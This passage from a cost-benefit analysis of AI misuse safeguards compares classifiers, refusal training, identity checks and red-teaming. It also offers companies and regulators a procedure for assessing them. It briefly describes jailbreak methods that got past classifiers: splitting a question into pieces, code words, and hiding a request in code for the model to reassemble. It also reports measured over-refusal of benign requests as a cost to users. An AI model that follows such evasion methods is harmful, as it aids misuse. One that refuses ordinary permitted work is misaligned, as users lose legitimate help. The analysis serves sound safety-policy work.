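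The assumed effect of red-teaming has some support. Testers found that attackers could get past Anthropic's first classifiers by splitting a harmful question into pieces or having the model answer in code words. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. With only two successes against the new design, the difference could easily be due to chance.

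That fix also increased the classifiers' computing cost by half. For a company that spends $2 billion a year running its model, the increase would have cost about $237 million a year, nearly five times the $50 million assumed for red-teaming and fixes. Later designs are much cheaper, but a company that budgets only for the testers can still badly underestimate the cost of fixing what they find.

### What each safeguard adds

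If the layers fail independently, refusal training, classifiers and identity checks together stop

1 − (0.50 × 0.20 × 0.70) = 93% of attacks.

Without the classifiers, 35% of attacks would get through instead of 7%, so the classifiers' marginal risk reduction is 28 percentage points. The same calculation gives 7 points for refusal training and 3 points for identity checks. Red-teaming that raises the classifiers' block rate from 80% to 90% reduces risk by another 3.5 points, because the share of attacks that get through falls from 7% to 3.5%.

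The marginal reductions of the three layers add up to only 38 points because more than one layer would stop each of the other 55% of attacks. A company that removed both refusal training and identity checks would lose 13 points, not the 10 that their marginal reductions add up to. An analyst who finds that two safeguards each fail the test should therefore recalculate after removing the first.

The 93% counts only blocked attacks, and a survey of 272 researchers suggests that harm falls by less. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the researchers saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities by 2030, and a chance of more than 20% without efforts to reduce the risk. Those efforts would therefore remove at least 40% of the risk. If 60% of blocked attackers succeed another way, the three layers remove 37%. The two figures may be close by coincidence,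 since the survey was not limited to safeguards on AI models, but their closeness suggests that 60% displacement is a reasonable case to test.

### The break-even points

A million false refusals a day at $5 each cost users about $1.8 billion a year. Computing costs would add only about $20 million. The table gives each safeguard's break-even value of L and its yearly net benefit at the three values of L if 60% of blocked attackers succeed another way.

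| | Classifiers | Identity checks | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk reduction | 28 points | 3 points | 3.5 points |
| Yearly cost | $1.8 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Break-even L, no displacement | $6.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Break-even L, 60% displacement | $16 billion | $8.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Net benefit if L is $100 billion | $9.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.35 billion |
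| Net benefit if L is $50 billion | $3.8 billion | $500 million | $650 million |
| Net benefit if L is $1 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$88 million | −$36 million |

Classifiers need the largest L to break even, but they bring by far the largest net benefit when L is high. A company that ranked the safeguards by break-even point alone might fund red-teaming but not the classifiers that red-teaming is meant to improve.

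A safeguard's break-even L also depends on which safeguards the company has already added. Once red-teaming has raised the classifiers to 90%, identity checks add only 1.5 points, and their break-even L doubles to $6.7 billion.

Refusal training is missing from the table because its cost is hard to separate from the cost of making the model. Developers teach a model to refuse in the same process that teaches it to follow instructions, with much of the same staff, data and computing. The false refusals caused by refusal training are also hard to separate from those caused by other safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their seven safeguards would together refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but they refused 83%.

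An analyst can still calculate the break-even cost of refusal training. With 60% displacement, the training's 7 points are worth $2.8 billion a year if L is $100 billion and $28 million if L is $1 billion. The first amount would easily cover the cost of the training, but the second might not cover the cost of even a modest number of false refusals.

### What one must believe about L

The $100 billion is Righetti's estimate of the yearly loss that AI would add through epidemics started by lone attackers. The average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion. An L of $100 billion is therefore equivalent to one additional epidemic of that size every 220 years. An L of $50 billion is equivalent to one every 440 years, and an L of $1 billion to one every 22,000 years.

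To set L at $100 billion, an analyst has to believe that the model, without safeguards, has crossed both of Righetti's capability thresholds, and has to count deaths in every country. If only American deaths count, L falls to about $4 billion, and with 60% displacement, red-teaming is the only safeguard worth its cost.

Righetti's estimate also covers all AI models together. If one company's model accounts for a quarter of the risk, its L is $25 billion. All three safeguards still pass with 60% displacement, but displacement is probably higher than that if the other three-quarters of the risk comes from equally capable models with weak safeguards.

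An L of $50 billion could mean that the model has crossed the thresholds and Righetti's reviewers, who expected about 6,000 additional deaths, are right. It could also mean that Righetti's estimate is right but there is only an even chance that the model has crossed the thresholds. All three safeguards are worthwhile in either case.

Someone who chooses $1 billion probably doubts that AI has crossed the thresholds. The lower ends of Righetti's 90% ranges, before and after the thresholds, differ by about 1,000 deaths a year, or $9 billion. The same difference in the reviewers' ranges is about $4 billion. Someone who accepts Righetti's estimate would have to put the chance that the model has crossed the thresholds at about 1% to reach $1 billion. A 1% chance was easier to defend for the mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial than it is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic judged could give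 an attacker significant uplift.

The researchers' survey, which defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, also points to a higher figure. Even at $100 billion, the smaller of these losses, a 20% chance by 2030 implies an L of at least $4 billion a year. Forecasters have misjudged such risks before, so $1 billion is still possible, but anyone who prefers it has to explain why the researchers are wrong.

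L is also higher if the safeguards cover cyberattacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* considers what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. It concludes that data-damaging worms would plausibly do billions of dollars of additional harm a year. In a 2025 survey for the study, respondents estimated the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. The median estimate was roughly three times as high if that capability was widely available.

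Suppose a skeptic about biological attacks accepts an estimate of $5 billion a year in harm from worms. With no displacement, red-teaming and identity checks are worth their cost, but classifiers are not. With 60% displacement, only red-teaming is worth its cost.

### Which changes reverse a verdict

With the starting values, all three safeguards pass at $50 billion and $100 billion and fail at $1 billion. The table shows the new break-even values of L when one input changes at a time.

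| Change | Classifiers | Identity checks | Red-teaming | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | |
| Measured traffic and refusal rate | $8.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | None |
| A false refusal costs $1 | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | None |
| A false refusal costs $35 | $46 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | None |
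| Refusal training stops no one who gets past the classifiers | $8.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion | Red-teaming passes at $1 billion |
| 60% of blocked attackers succeed another way | $16 billion | $8.3 billion | $3.6 billion | None |
| 90% of blocked attackers succeed another way | $65 billion | $33 billion | $14 billion | Classifiers fail at $50 billion |
| No epidemic kills over 100 million people | $6.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 billion | None, though the $100 billion falls to between $16 billion and $44 billion |

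The cost assigned to a false refusal affects the result only for classifiers. If L is $100 billion and nobody succeeds another way, classifiers pass as long as the average false refusal costs less than $77. If L is $1 billion, that threshold falls to 77 cents.

Prices offer a rough check on the $5 figure. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request with 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 7 cents. People may value an answer at far more than its price, but if users commonly lost $5 when they got a weaker model's answer to such a request, Anthropic could probably charge much more than 7 cents. So $5 looks high for everyday questions, though it is probably too low for long agent tasks and specialists' work.

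Overlap between refusal training and classifiers makes both worth less, but it makes red-teaming worth more. If refusal training stops no one who gets past the classifiers, then using red-teaming to halve the classifiers' misses prevents twice as many attacks as it would without the overlap.

The result for identity checks is more fragile. Their 3 points come entirely from stopping attackers who get past both other layers, and those attackers may be the ones who know how to get a stolen account. Under the earlier two-layer formula, if the identity check's failures have a correlation of 0.2 with those of the other two layers combined, the check's break-even L rises from $3.3 billion to $40 billion. At a correlation of about 0.22, the check adds nothing, so no value of L can justify its cost.

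With the starting values and a high L of $100 billion, classifiers would break even unless more than 93% of blocked attackers succeeded another way (displacement). Righetti's figure includes only the harm that AI adds, so it already leaves out attackers who would succeed without AI. An analyst who uses it should therefore count only switches to other AI models as displacement.

The upper limit on losses changes L, not the break-even points. Righetti compared several estimates based on past epidemics, and most of these estimates imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The $100 billion figure is based on 2.5 million deaths, so scaling it down in proportion gives an L of $16 billion to $44 billion. That is still enough for every safeguard to break even if there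 is no displacement.

Several plausible changes together can reverse the verdicts even when none does so alone. If 60% of blocked attackers succeed another way and a false refusal costs $35, classifiers need an L of $114 billion to break even. If displacement is 60% and L is $16 billion, they roughly break even. Anyone who wants to defend classifiers to a skeptical regulator should therefore measure displacement and the cost of false refusals before refining the forecast of the largest epidemics.

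### Screening all traffic or only high-risk subjects

A company that applied its classifier only to requests about high-risk subjects, such as virology, would eliminate 98% of false refusals if those subjects made up 2% of requests and errors were spread evenly over all traffic.

False refusals aren't spread evenly across traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on ordinary traffic. If 80% of false refusals are in the high-risk subjects, not screening other traffic avoids only the remaining 20%, which saves about $365 million a year.

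The saving also makes screening less effective, because attackers can disguise the subject of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack in which the user scatters a dangerous question through computer code and asks the model to reassemble it. A system that sorted requests by apparent subject might treat this as programming and not screen it. If a tenth of the attackers whom the classifier would otherwise stop got through this way, screening the other traffic would prevent 2.8% of L and break even at an L of $13 billion, or $33 billion with 60% displacement. It would be worth doing if L were $50 billion or $100 billion, but not if L were $1 billion.

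In practice, a company has to screen all traffic to find the high-risk requests. Anthropic runs its automated checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, including the files and search results that the model reads. A two-stage design lets a company afford a larger second classifier, and Sharma and colleagues found that, at the same resistance to attack, larger classifiers generally make fewer mistakes on chemistry questions. In the example, doubling the $20 million computing bill would pay for itself if it reduced false refusals by just over 1%.

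Developers choose separately how much to block within a high-risk subject. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one outside tester saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a general index, mostly science questions, and another found refusal rates of nearly 100% in biology and cybersecurity.

Suppose a company blocks all 20 million legitimate requests a day in its high-risk subjects, instead of the 800,000 that its ordinary classifier blocks. If each affected user gets a weaker model's answer and loses $1, the additional blocking costs $7 billion a year. If it raises the share of attackers stopped from 80% to 90%, it prevents another 3.5% of L, so it breaks even when L is $200 billion and is too expensive even if L is $100 billion. It might be worth the cost in Righetti's scenario where AI also helps discover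 new viruses, which adds an expected loss of about $440 billion a year, but not with 60% displacement.

Broad blocking makes more sense as a temporary measure, as when Anthropic used it to avoid delaying Fable 5. Blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8, the model everyone would have had to use during a delay. Compared with waiting, the broad block therefore left biology users little worse off and let everyone else use the better model. That advantage disappeared once a narrower classifier was ready.

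Refusing more requests doesn't always stop more of the dangerous ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often models refused toxin sequences and benign ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the benign sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% and 38%. The 7-point difference for toxins could be due to chance, but the 31-point difference for benign sequences is too large for that. If refusing a sequence had the same value for both models, most of Sonnet 5's additional refusals would hurt users while adding little or no safety.

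A company can set the boundary more precisely by testing categories of requests separately. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block everything in the first two and allow benign use, but they also block a large fraction of low-risk dual use, which includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Blocking low-risk dual use needs the most scrutiny because it prevents relatively little harm and affects many defenders.

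Narrowing the scope helps identity checks even more. If each check takes $5 of a person's time, $100 million a year covers 20 million people. Checking all of ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users would cost about $3.5 billion. If a company checks only the million people who want restricted capabilities, and spends $5 on each on top of the $5 of their time, the cost is $10 million. If this narrower check stops as many attackers, the break-even L falls from $3.3 billion to about $330 million, or $830 million with 60% displacement, so the check passes even when L is $1 billion.

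OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a check of this kind. Reviewing an applicant's institution and research purpose takes longer than checking a passport and could cost far more than $5. At $1 billion with 60% displacement and a million applicants, the check would break even if the company and its applicants together spent $12 per applicant.

### A procedure for companies and regulators

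*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer can use safeguard tests to estimate risk. The developer estimates the risk without the model, then with the model but no safeguards, and finally with the safeguards. For the last estimate, the developer measures how much time and money attackers need to get past the safeguards and compares this with what they are willing to spend. The following procedure adds costs and displacement to those steps.

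1. Choose the kind of attack, the period, and whose losses and costs to count. Use the same choices for every input, so that losses from biological attacks aren't compared with the cost of a classifier that also covers cyberattacks.
2. Estimate the expected yearly loss without the model and with the model but no safeguards. The difference is the L to use. Give a low, a central and a high value, and say what someone would have to believe to hold each.
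3. Attack the complete system, then repeat the attacks with each safeguard turned off. Estimate what share of attackers would give up at the measured cost, weighted by the harm they could do.
4. Count false refusals by field of work, and ask the affected users what they lost. Add the company's spending on computing, staff and fixes, as well as any harm from slower defensive work.
5. Test which other models would help a blocked attacker, and estimate the share of attackers who would succeed with them. A regulator should also repeat the calculation with the safeguard required of every company, since this could greatly reduce displacement.
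6. Calculate the break-even L for each safeguard at the margin. If one fails, look for a narrower or cheaper version, then recalculate the others before removing anything else.
7. Change each input over its plausible range, alone and together with displacement. Spend the next research budget on whichever input could most easily reverse the decision.
8. Publish the inputs, except for details that would help attackers, and repeat the calculation when a more capable model comes out, someone publishes a jailbreak, or an open-weight model catches up.
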